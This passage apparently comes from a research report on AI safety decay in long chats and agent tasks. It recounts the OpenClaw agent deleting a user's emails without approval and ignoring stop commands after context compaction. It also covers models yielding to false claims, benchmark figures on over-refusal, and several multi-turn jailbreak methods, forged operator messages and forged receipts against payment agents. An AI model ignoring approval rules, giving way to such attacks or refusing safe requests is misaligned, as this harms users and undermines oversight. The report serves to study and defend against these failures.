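In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described such an incident with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval. According to Yue's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

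Compaction may not be the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and may have missed one. A lost rule also can't explain why the agent kept going after Yue sent messages telling it to stop, since those messages were new.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue" and deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 where the rule was lost. The message to continue came only after compaction, so it may also have contributed to the deletions.

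Chen (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Governance Decay* by giving agents the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Seven models never broke the rule while they could read it in full, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. In a check on five of the models, agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of runs when the summary did not. Length did not cause the violations, at least for GLM-5.1. That model obeyed the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, broke it in 60% of runs when Chen removed the rule from the summary, and obeyed again when Chen put it back.

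Compaction mostly weakened compliance with rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. It raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. Models refuse to reveal a customer's social security number even without a rule against it, but they can't infer that purchases above $100 need approval.

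How often summaries lose rules depends heavily on the test. The summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept on average 17% of the rules inserted into histories of about 100,000 tokens. Many of those histories were separate conversations on similar topics joined together, so a summariser may have treated a rule from an early conversation as out of date. But no method kept more than 28.6% even of the rules that occurred naturally in single programming tasks.

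Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real programming sessions, where summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out much of what it is building from the files it has written, but it can't learn from them what the user forbade.

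In a separate experiment, Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two, although the software's instructions explicitly required keeping constraints. Losses can build up because a later summary can't restore what an earlier one left out. Part of the increase may instead come from a change in the mix of models, since GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 dropped more rules than Claude Opus 4.6 and also compacted very often. But Chen found a similar build-up in a direct test, where violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

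Agents that lose their rules don't necessarily break them as a result. In the programming task, the cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't have started it. Task scores were also no use as a warning, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however often their histories were compacted.

### Where to store standing rules

The simplest precaution is to keep rules where compaction doesn't change them. Chen put the same rule in different places and compared violations before and after compaction. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. They rose by 50 points when it was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

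Users usually can't write to the system prompt, and many rules come up during the work. The software can instead copy each rule to a separate list and add the list back after every compaction. In Chen's main test, this brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the ordinary history.

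Wang and colleagues had a small model write the list by reading every user message and picking out the rules. It captured 90% to 95% of them and took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. It would miss a rule in a company document, because it reads only what the user writes. The list also needs updating when a user withdraws a rule, and attackers can exploit this. In Chen's tests, a message forged to look like a policy update from the operator raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the stored rules as coming from the operator reduced this only to 10%.

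Saving the entire history to a file is a weaker solution. Salle and colleagues found that it didn't improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it. They didn't measure whether it preserved any rules, but an agent has little reason to search an old file for a rule that its summary doesn't mention.

### When to start a fresh context

Developers can also divide a long task among several shorter histories, each starting with a written brief instead of everything that came before. This makes most sense when one part of the work is finished and its result is easy to state and check, or when the agent has gone wrong. The experiments on inherited drift suggest that a correct system prompt often can't undo the effects of a bad history, and in the split tasks described earlier, repeating all the information helped less than starting over.

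Restarting an agent with a fresh history can save computation. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens, and reads its whole history before every step. It processes about 40 million tokens of history. If the same work were split into four histories of 50 steps, each starting with a 5,000-token brief, the agent would process about 11 million.

The main drawback of fresh contexts is lost information. The brief given to each agent is another summary, so it can omit a rule just as compaction can, and every brief has to include the stored list of rules. Splitting the work can also hide harm. Agents with the full history failed to recognise attacks made up of harmless-looking steps, and an agent that sees only a quarter of the steps is even less likely to recognise one. Some part of the system therefore has to check the combined result. Salle and colleagues left comparing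 fresh contexts with compaction to future work, so it is unclear which method loses more.

### What to confirm before an irreversible action

Storing a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. When Wang and colleagues restated the approval rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. For irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, it is safer to build a check into the software that carries them out. For instance, the delete tool could require the user to approve a specific list of emails before it runs.

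The check should use the user's original words and the current state of the system, not the agent's summary of them. It has to confirm that the user approved this action on these items and that the approval still applies. In several BLINDSPOT scenarios, a permission that was valid earlier in the task has expired by the time the agent acts. The check also has to come immediately before the action, since an agent may begin a harmful task and refuse only partway through.

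Every confirmation takes some of the user's time. If an agent makes 20 irreversible changes and each takes half a minute to review, the user spends ten minutes reviewing them, and an agent working overnight may wait until morning for an answer. Asking for one approval for a whole batch is faster, but the user is more likely to overlook a mistake in it. Developers can avoid some interruptions by making actions reversible, for example by moving deleted emails to a folder that the software empties after 30 days. That takes extra storage, and it doesn't work for a payment or an email that has already been sent.

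## What restores safe behaviour in long conversations

Software can hold back an agent's payment until the user confirms it, but a chat reply can do harm as soon as the user reads it. Chat developers therefore try to keep the replies safe. They can remind the model of its rules, trim the conversation history, train the model differently or end conversations that seem to be turning harmful. Each method has helped in at least some tests, but several also made models less useful to people with harmless requests.

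### Reminders

To measure how much safety models lose over several turns, *SafeMT* started from 2,000 harmful requests with images. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash expanded each request into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. The researchers edited refusals out of these dialogues, because a refusal in the history could remind the tested model of its safety rules. The histories are therefore more favourable to an attacker than many real ones. The table shows the share of harmful replies:

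| Target | Single prompt | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 17 models | 19% | 33% | 44% | 45% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 36% | 47% | 49% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 11% | 19% | 30% | 35% | 42% |
| InternVL3-78B | 13% | 22% | 39% | 38% | 43% |

The first added turn accounts for almost half of the average increase. Five models did slightly better at six turns than at four, but all 17 did worst at eight.

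*SafeMT* proposes adding a small second model, called a moderator, that reads the dialogue and the image. It predicts which harmful request the user is working towards and the topic of that request. The target model then receives this prediction and the safety rule for that topic as a system prompt. The moderator made most of the tested open models clearly safer, and it worked better than a guard model trained on single exchanges. It helped most with medical, legal and financial questions, where a safe answer needs a disclaimer that it isn't professional advice.

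The moderator helped the two LLaVA-NeXT models only a little, perhaps because a reminder only works if the target model follows instructions well. It also made both Llama 3.2 models refuse too often. The moderator was trained on 7,000 examples from the benchmark itself, so it may be less accurate on dialogues written differently.

Leins and colleagues compared five versions of a reminder in their 14-turn conversations with simulated students. Some models received the full persona again, and others received a two-sentence request to remember it. The software sent these either after turns 4, 8 and 12 or whenever the symptom rating moved more than about 4 points from its starting value. In the fifth version, a monitor model checked which symptoms had faded and wrote a specific correction. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply.

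| Reminder | Timing | Median number sent | Reduction in the later rate of decline | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence request | Fixed | 3 | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two-sentence request | After drift | 5 | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full persona | Fixed | 3 | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona | After drift | 4 | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific correction | After drift | 3 | 87% | 18.9 |

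Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no overall advantage over giving reminders on a fixed schedule. Waiting can only correct a decline that has already happened, and here it didn't reduce the number of reminders. The effect of a reminder also wore off quickly. With the fixed schedule, ratings stayed about level over the two turns after a reminder and fell by about 5 points over two turns without one.

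The specific corrections did far better, but the monitor wrote them from the same 18 symptom ratings that measured the outcome. Some of the gain may therefore come from coaching the model on the symptoms being scored. The corrections also require a lot of computation, since four judge models had to rate the conversation after every second turn, whereas a fixed reminder adds only a few sentences.

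None of these conversations tested refusals. Slowing the decline also helps less with a safety rule than with a persona, because a model playing a student is still partly in character when it mentions fewer symptoms, whereas giving dangerous instructions even once is a failure.

### Resets and trimmed histories

A reminder leaves the old conversation in place, and *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested whether that matters in models that users had pressed to accept false claims. The researchers told the model to start afresh, had the user withdraw the claim, or put the reset in a system instruction. These messages restored the model's normal behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and question set. Asking the model to check the facts did so in 3.

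Removing, shortening, summarising or rebuilding the history worked much more reliably. But deleting only the turn with the strongest pressure was not enough. In five combinations where the pressure had a lasting effect, this lowered the measured effect only from 0.46 to 0.41, well within the margin of error, so most of the effect evidently came from the other turns.

These results concern false claims, but in the STAR experiments by Li and colleagues, target models also complied less with harmful requests after the researchers shortened the conversation history. A user can get the same benefit by opening a new chat.

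Discarding earlier text also removes everything useful in it. A user who mentioned a nut allergy at turn 2 has to mention it again, and a student has to re-explain which step of a proof was confusing. A summary preserves some of this information, but it can drop a rule, as compaction does in agents.

Trimming can also remove the evidence that a request is dangerous. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of conversations about images, includes an example with people standing on a cliff. The user first asks for the best place to push someone off and later asks which rocks might give way. Without the first message, the later question could come from a careful hiker. Trimming can likewise remove a mention of suicidal intent or earlier refusals, which make many models more likely to refuse again.

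Software could instead keep the user's messages and discard the model's concessions. This would probably help in some conversations and do little in others, because hiding the model's replies made a clear difference in only some of the five conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues analysed.

### Training on whole conversations

*SaFeR-Steer* changes the model rather than its history. The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which processes images and text, with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

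1. The model first learns from 12,934 example dialogues, averaging about six turns, in which every reply is safe.
2. It then talks to a tutor model, which scores each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness and writes the next message to exploit any weakness.
3. The scores for one conversation become a single reward.
4. The model has five such conversations from each starting point. Training makes its replies in the better ones more probable and its replies in the worse ones less probable.

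If $r_t$ is the combined score at turn $t$, from 0 to 1, the reward for a conversation of $T$ turns is

$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

A ten-turn conversation with nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has a high average of 0.82 despite the failure, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the reward is only 0.46. Every reply in the conversation receives the same signal, so a good refusal at turn 2 becomes less probable if a failure at turn 7 lowers the reward. The method relies on many conversations to average out such errors.

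The results improved on every measure of the whole conversation:

| Measure | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival through turn 8 | 6% | 68% | 13% | 71% |
| Conversations with an unsafe reply | 82% | 32% | 68% | 28% |
| Conversations with a failed final reply | 56% | 3% | 44% | 3% |

The last two rows suggest that the trained models also recover better. Before training, the number of conversations that ended in a failure was about two thirds of the number with any unsafe reply. Afterwards it was about a tenth.

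In the survival figures, a reply fails if it scores below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, so refusals with no explanation count as failures along with harmful replies. When only harmful replies, those with negative scores, counted as failures, survival through turn 10 still rose from 9% to 80%.

Even after training, harmful replies are more common in longer dialogues. On *SafeMT*, the trained 3B model gave harmful replies in 6% of two-turn dialogues and 21% of eight-turn dialogues. The untrained model's rates were 26% and 34%, so the reduction from training shrank from about 19 percentage points to 13.

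Most of the improvement came from the example dialogues, which raised the 3B model's average safety pass rate from 13% to 42%. Training with the tutor then raised it to 56%. When the same two steps used single exchanges, the pass rate reached only 22% after the first and 17% after the second. Replacing the special reward lowered the pass rate by 4.5 points, so the reward contributed much less than the conversations. The procedure takes more computation than ordinary safety training because the model has to hold thousands of conversations with a tutor that reads and scores every reply.

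### Training on single replies

*TRACE* gives a training signal only on the first turn, with a separate signal for each token in the reply. It compares the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. A token in a refusal gets more weight in training if the original model gives it a much higher probability than the copy does. Earlier tokens get some of this weight too, so the "I" in "I cannot help" gains weight from the "cannot" that follows. In harmful replies, the method trains the model to make the tokens whose probability has risen most since training began, and their likely substitutes, less probable.

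Across five models and seven multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate was 29%, compared with 52% for the best competing method on each model. On Llama-3.1-8B, training lowered the average from 60% to 27%. These rates cover whole conversations, so they don't show at which turns the remaining failures occurred. One adaptive attack still succeeded against Qwen-3.5-9B in 77% of cases.

This seems to contradict *SaFeR-Steer*, where single-exchange training gave poor results. But the standard methods tested in *TRACE* also carried over badly, and five of the seven made Llama-3.1-8B more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. Whether a refusal carries over can therefore depend on which parts of a reply the training rewards, as well as on the length of the training examples.

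The gain came with more unnecessary refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.2% of safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, up from 5.5%. A milder setting reduced this to 12.2% but raised the attack success rate to 31%.

### Whether small risks add up

*TRACE* also argues that a small risk at each turn can become a large one over a conversation. The argument relies partly on the union bound given earlier, under which the attack success rate can't exceed the sum, over all turns, of the share of replies that are unsafe. With a 1% risk per turn, at most 50% of 50-turn conversations contain an unsafe reply, whether or not the failures are independent, but the true figure could be as low as 1%. At 3% per turn, the bound passes 100% at turn 34 and no longer rules anything out. The bound therefore can't show that risks accumulate.

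A second inequality gives a lower bound on the risk. If the hazard is at least $p$ at every turn, the chance of at least one unsafe reply after $T$ turns is at least $1-(1-p)^T$. For $p$ = 1%, that is 39% after 50 turns and 63% after 100. The bound requires that the hazard never drop below $p$, but in many of the tests described earlier, it fell after the first few turns. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves at every turn, the chance of an unsafe reply never exceeds 2%, however long the conversation.

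The union bound is more useful for setting a target. A developer who wants at most 1% of 50-turn conversations to contain an unsafe reply can guarantee this by keeping the risk at each turn below 0.02%. But the developer has to measure that risk on the conversation histories that occur at each turn, because a score on single prompts covers only turn 1.

### Forecasting the first failure

A monitor can also estimate risk during the conversation. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a program called RECAST that reads the conversation after every turn. It uses the latest exchange, recent changes and relevant earlier passages to estimate the chance that the first unsafe reply will come one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. It gives a warning if the chance of an unsafe reply within three turns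 is more than 50%.

RECAST predicted 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and wrongly flagged 12.3% of harmless conversations. In conversations of at least eight turns, it caught 93.2% of failures but flagged 19.3% of harmless ones. Longer conversations provide more evidence but also more chances for a false alarm.

If attacks were rare, false alarms would far outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are heading for a failure. At the average rates, RECAST would correctly flag 88 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 12,300 others. Real users would probably trigger fewer false alarms, because Lin and colleagues designed their harmless conversations to resemble the harmful ones. Even so, a warning alone would be a poor reason to end a conversation.

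The program also did much worse against live attacks. When it ended every conversation it warned about, the attack success rate fell from 71.5% to 45.9%. If it had warned in time in 88% of successful attacks, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. Unfamiliar attack methods explain only part of the gap, since even the success rate of methods in the training data fell only from 62.2% to 36.6%.

A rival safeguard that assesses the history without forecasting did equally well, at 45.7%. RECAST is fast enough to use, adding about 0.05 seconds per turn. A developer could use its warnings to trigger a stricter check of the next few replies, which would inconvenience a harmless user much less than closing the chat.

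### The cost to harmless users

In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness on matching pairs of conversations. Both versions use the same image and differ in one message, which makes the user's aim harmful or harmless. In some pairs the aim becomes clear only at the last of three turns, and in others the user states it at the start. A judge model scored safety in the harmful version and helpfulness in the harmless one, each from 1 to 5:

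| Model | Safety, aim clear at the end | Helpfulness, aim clear at the end | Safety, aim stated first | Helpfulness, aim stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 3.48 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 2.78 |

Some models inferred harmful intent too often. When the user stated the aim first, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the right description of that aim in 96% of questions about harmful users but only 73% of those about harmless ones. GPT-5.2 had the best helpfulness score in those conversations and tied for the best safety score, so a cautious model can still be helpful. All the dialogues have three turns, so the test can't show whether models become more suspicious as a conversation goes on.

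The choice of safeguard also matters. On the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, one defensive prompt raised safety from 2.42 to 3.74 when the user's aim became clear at the end and from 2.87 to 4.05 when the user stated it first. Helpfulness stayed level or rose slightly. Another method, which uses a scoring model to steer the wording of each reply, lowered helpfulness from 3.65 to 2.77 in the conversations with a stated aim. However, with the defensive prompt, the model recognised a harmful aim in only 54% of questions in those same conversations, down from 76%.

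### Limits on conversation length

A cap on the number of turns prevents only failures that would have come after it. Most of the rise in *SafeMT* happens too early for a cap to prevent. Four-turn dialogues already had an average rate of 44%, compared with 49% at eight turns. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, between 39% and 62% of replies were already unsafe at turn 6.

An attacker can also open a new chat and try again. The new chat contains none of the earlier refusals, so a cap on conversation length could even help attackers against models that become firmer after refusing.

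A cap makes more sense for people who aren't trying to get past the safeguards. Someone whose delusion has grown over weeks would start over with a model that hasn't yet agreed with them. But as the Brooks case suggests, stored memories can carry the user's story into a new conversation. A cap would have to clear those memories too, and the user could still repeat the story.

A fixed cap on conversation length burdens everyone else who has long conversations, such as programmers, students and novelists. It may be hardest on a person in crisis, who would be cut off partway through and have to explain everything again. A cap is easiest to justify for a narrow service, such as a bank's assistant, where few customers need more than a handful of turns. A general assistant could instead suggest a new chat and carry over the facts the user wants to keep, along with any signs of danger.

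## How many turns a safety test should cover

A developer who doesn't cap conversation length needs to know how safe the model is at the lengths people reach. Most published tests stop after ten turns or fewer. They catch many failures, because first failures tend to come early, but they provide no direct evidence about how the model behaves at turn 50.

### Turn budgets in current tests

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 10,389 prewritten attacks of two to six turns each. Of the four older collections they compare it with, three stop at ten turns or fewer, and the fourth, written by people, ranges from 2 to 34. Tests in which a model writes the attack during the conversation have similar limits. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allows five turns, and *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) allows eight. In *TRACE*, one attack method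 stops after seven turns and another after ten, but both get three attempts.

The leading developers publish less detail. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states how many turns the conversations had in the suicide and self-harm tests described earlier. Anthropic added conversation tests on election integrity with Claude Opus 5, which failed them less often than Opus 4.8 did.

A turn limit alone doesn't show how much the attacker could try. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues ran five attack methods with up to 50 messages to the target per request, counting retries and restarts, and then with at most ten. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

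| Attack method | Up to 50 messages | Up to 10 messages | Up to 10 messages, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 18% |

Chain of Attack's score dropped about 35 points because of the smaller budget and another 35 because of the stricter judging, moving it from first place to third. Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last, almost entirely because of the judging.

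### Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the network equipment company Cisco. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The models also faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all, or about 466 each, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. They ran without the system prompts and content filters of finished products. Conley and Chang don't state a turn limit. (Their average of 4.8 attacks per conversation isn't a number of turns, since one attack can span several.)

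The last column of this table is a calculation from their results. It shows how many independent single prompts, each with the success rate in the second column, would produce the multi-turn rate:

| Target | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Independent prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
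| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5.3 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | less than 1 |

GPT-5.4 failed nine times as often in the multi-turn test, but ten independent single-turn tries would raise the failure rate as much. For the first six models, between two and ten extra chances could explain the whole gap between single-turn and multi-turn results. They probably explain less than that, because repeated tries at the same request tend to have the same result. In the survey by Li and colleagues, up to ten retries added only 2 to 6 points.

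Extra attempts can only add successes, so they can't explain the result for Nova 2 Lite. The two tests must also have differed in their requests or in the type of attack. Cisco's researchers chose prompts partly for their high success rates, so neither column estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use.

Comparisons within a column are sounder. Grok 4.1 Fast took the same multi-turn test with and without reasoning, and reasoning halved its failure rate. The ranking of the models also changed considerably between the two tests, so a buyer who looked only at single prompts could pick the wrong model. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review whenever a model's two rates differ by more than 15 points, which was the case for eight of the 15 models. Reviewers would still have to work out whether the difference came from the conversation, the number of attempts or the material.

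### A control with equal attempts

A fair comparison uses the same requests, attacker, judge and number of messages in both conditions. In one condition, the attacker sends ten messages in a single conversation. In the other, it sends each of the ten messages in a new conversation but can still read all the earlier replies. The conditions then differ only in whether the target can see the earlier messages and replies.

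Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, ran something close to this. Their targets did office tasks, such as extracting action items from meeting notes, and the attacker controlled part of the text. In the main experiment, the attacker had up to 15 attempts and remembered them all, while the target started fresh each time. These are the combined results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

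| Attempts allowed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.3% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 11.4% |

The increase came from extra attempts and from what the attacker learned. The curve resembles that of a target that gradually gives way, but this target had no memory, so repeated attempts couldn't have worn it down. In a smaller experiment with 15 attempts in both conditions, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 cases when it could read its earlier attempts and in none when it couldn't.

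Attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 cases when the target had no memory and in 17 of 54 when it had one. Successes fell further, to 8 of 54, when the attacker also received instructions suited to a target with a memory. Almost all of the first drop came from the meeting notes task, where successes fell from 13 to 1 out of 18. Results on the other two tasks barely changed, so this isn't evidence that memory generally protects a target. But it means a test limited to one long conversation can miss an attacker who does better by opening new ones.

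Other comparisons differ on how much the turns themselves contribute to an attack's success. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) put the same content into one message or several, and the success rates differed by up to 50% for some models. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacker limited to one message with a larger token budget reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, compared with 77.4% for an attacker allowed up to three turns.

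The type of attack may explain some of this disagreement. *APort Vault* (2026) tested payment agents with nearly equal numbers of single-turn and multi-turn trials. Forged receipts led to an unauthorised transfer in 1 of 2,184 single-turn trials and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn trials. False claims of authority worked in 5 of 18,885 single-turn trials and 13 of 17,666 multi-turn trials. One technique can therefore produce nearly all of an average multi-turn effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting success both per attempt and in total, along with what the tester does after an early success.

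### What a test of a given length can find

By the formula in the previous section, a constant hazard of 0.5% per turn gives:

| Turns in the test | Conversations with a failure |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |

A hazard of 0.5% is realistic for a fairly resistant target. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, about 0.5% of the remaining attacks succeeded at each of the last five attempts. At that rate, a developer who runs 20 five-turn conversations would probably see no failures, even though 39% of 100-turn conversations would contain at least one.

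The rule of three shows how much a result of zero failures can exclude. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so zero failures rule out rates above $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The last column of this table assumes that each tested conversation had five turns and that the hazard stays constant up to turn 100:

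| Conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate not excluded | The same hazard over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 88% |
| 100 | 3% | 46% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

A model that completes 300 five-turn conversations without a failure could still fail in almost one of every five 100-turn conversations. If the risk of failure per turn rises after turn 5, the true rate could be even higher, and the five-turn test would not detect the increase.

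The limit also applies only to the attacker and requests tested. The attacker without a memory failed in all 36 cases, which rules out a success rate above roughly 8% (Jain and colleagues give 9.6%, using a slightly different method). But the attacker with a memory succeeded 36% of the time on the same tasks. OpenAI likewise cautions, in a note added to the GPT-6 Astra system card, that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

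### Longer tests can give false reassurance

Late turns are evidence of a model's safety only if the attacker is still attacking. Suppose a model has a hazard of 0.5% per turn under attack, and a test runs for 50 turns, but every attacker drifts into small talk after turn 15. About 7% of conversations will contain a failure, compared with 22% if the attackers had kept going. A tester who assumes the attacks lasted all 50 turns would estimate the hazard at 0.15%, less than a third of its true value.

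Drift can appear in short tests too. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed that their untrained attacker model drifted from the harmful objective to harmless requests in later turns. Prewritten attacks such as those in *MultiBreak* avoid drift during the test, but they can't adapt to the target. When Jain and colleagues replayed saved attacks, 67% of the replays worked against the original target and only 12% against a different one. A fixed set of messages can therefore make a new model look safer than it is.

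### Checks on a long test

The most basic check is to label every attacker message as on or off task and report the share on task at each turn. The label should depend on whether the message serves the objective, not on its tone. Song and colleagues discard attacks whose text is too dissimilar from the original harmful request. That filter could wrongly reject messages that lay the groundwork for an attack if it were applied to single messages. With good labels, a tester can divide the number of first failures by the number of on-task turns before them, which removes much of the distortion caused by attackers drifting off task.

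For a stronger check, the tester can save a conversation at turns 10 and 50, then give a new attacker five turns from each point. If the new attacker succeeds more often from turn 50, the target has probably weakened, because the attacker is equally fresh in both cases. Both points should come from the same conversation, since conversations that reach turn 50 without a successful attack are harder to break on average. The new attacker should read its objective and a short brief rather than all 50 turns, because the target's polite replies may otherwise distract it from its objective immediately.

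To find out whether length itself matters, the tester can put the same harmful request after a harmless history with as many turns and tokens as the attack's history. This adapts the comparison of equally long histories suggested earlier for delusional messages. A comparison with no history can't isolate the effect of length, because a history adds both length and content. In the five-turn test of *Automating Deception* (2025), for example, a conversation history raised attack success by up to 32 percentage points for GPT models, but the increase could have come from the length, the content or both.

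Judges need their own test on long transcripts, because small error rates add up over many turns. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a safe target will appear to fail in 5% of five-turn conversations and 63% of 100-turn ones, assuming the errors are independent. Feng and colleagues note that a model judge can vary its verdicts even with randomness set to zero. An attack that stops as soon as the judge flags a reply will therefore record some of the judge's mistakes as successes. A second judge or a person should check the replies that count as first failures. To measure missed failures, the tester can place known unsafe replies at different points in long transcripts and count how many the judge finds.

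Finally, testers should report turns before the first failure separately from turns after it, as Salmani and Lewis recommend, because a single safe-response rate mixes new failures with repeated ones.

### Many short tests or fewer long ones

If the hazard is constant, only the total number of turns matters for finding at least one failure. If it changes during a conversation, the two designs find different problems. This table shows the chance of finding at least one failure with 1,000 turns of testing:

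| Hazard | 200 conversations of 5 turns | 10 conversations of 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% at every turn | 99% | 99% |
| 2% in the first five turns, then zero | over 99% | 64% |
| Zero in the first 20 turns, then 2% | 0% | over 99% |

The published evidence mostly resembles the second row, which favours many short tests. Short tests also cover more scenarios, and an error in one attacker or one opening request affects fewer of the results. But the third row can't be dismissed, because short tests would never reveal it. In *BLINDSPOT*, half of Claude Opus 4.6's few failures came after turn 8.

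Stronger targets may also take longer to break. In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026), where attacks could last up to ten turns, one method needed an average of three or four turns against open models and five to eight against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the averages include failed attacks that used all ten turns, part of this difference arises because more attacks failed, not because successful ones took longer. Still, a five-turn limit chosen by testing weak models could be too short for strong ones.

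Long conversations take more compute because the target has to process the history again at every turn. At 500 tokens per turn, the target processes about 1 million tokens of history across the 200 short conversations above and about 25 million across the ten long ones. Testers can reduce the compute needed to test late turns by reusing saved histories. Running 200 conversations in full just to examine turns 96 to 100 would take about 495 million tokens, while starting 20 fresh attackers from each of ten saved histories would take about 71 million, including the tokens used to produce the histories. However, 20 attacks on the same history provide less evidence than 20 attacks on different ones.

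Most developers would be sensible to make most of their test conversations short and varied, at five to ten turns each, and use a smaller set of long histories to check whether attacks succeed more often late in a conversation. If the fresh attackers do no better at turn 50 than at turn 10, there is little reason to run more full-length tests. If they do better, the developer should test more points in between to find where the success rate starts to rise.

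### Matching the length to real use

According to Cisco, neither the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST nor Article 15 of the EU AI Act specifies what kind of interaction to test. Developers therefore have to choose how many turns to test, and their usage records are the best guide.

The length of a typical conversation is a poor guide to how many turns a safety test should cover. Suppose 99% of chats have five turns and 1% have 500. A five-turn test covers 99% of chats, but about half of all replies come from the long ones. People who talk to a chatbot for weeks are also more likely to have delusions or emotional dependence that the model might reinforce. A bank's assistant may need only ten-turn tests, while a companion or general assistant needs some tests that run for hundreds of turns and carry stored memories into new chats.

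For deliberate attacks, the number of chats an attacker starts matters as well as the length of each one. OpenAI has worked on safeguards for GPT-6 Astra that use context from several conversations. Testing such a safeguard requires an attacker that can start new chats and use what it learned in earlier ones, with a limit on its total messages across all chats rather than on the turns in each.

The number of user messages is a poor measure of length for agents, so a test should instead match the number of steps, the amount of tool output and the number of compactions in real tasks. Conley and Chang acknowledge that their tests may under-represent long tasks and failures involving tools. In Chen's experiment, rule violations were still building up over four rounds of compaction, so a test that ends after the first round could miss most of them. The test should give the agent a chance to take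 the forbidden action near the end of the task as well as at the start, because an agent that refuses to delete a file at step 3 may have lost the rule by step 300.
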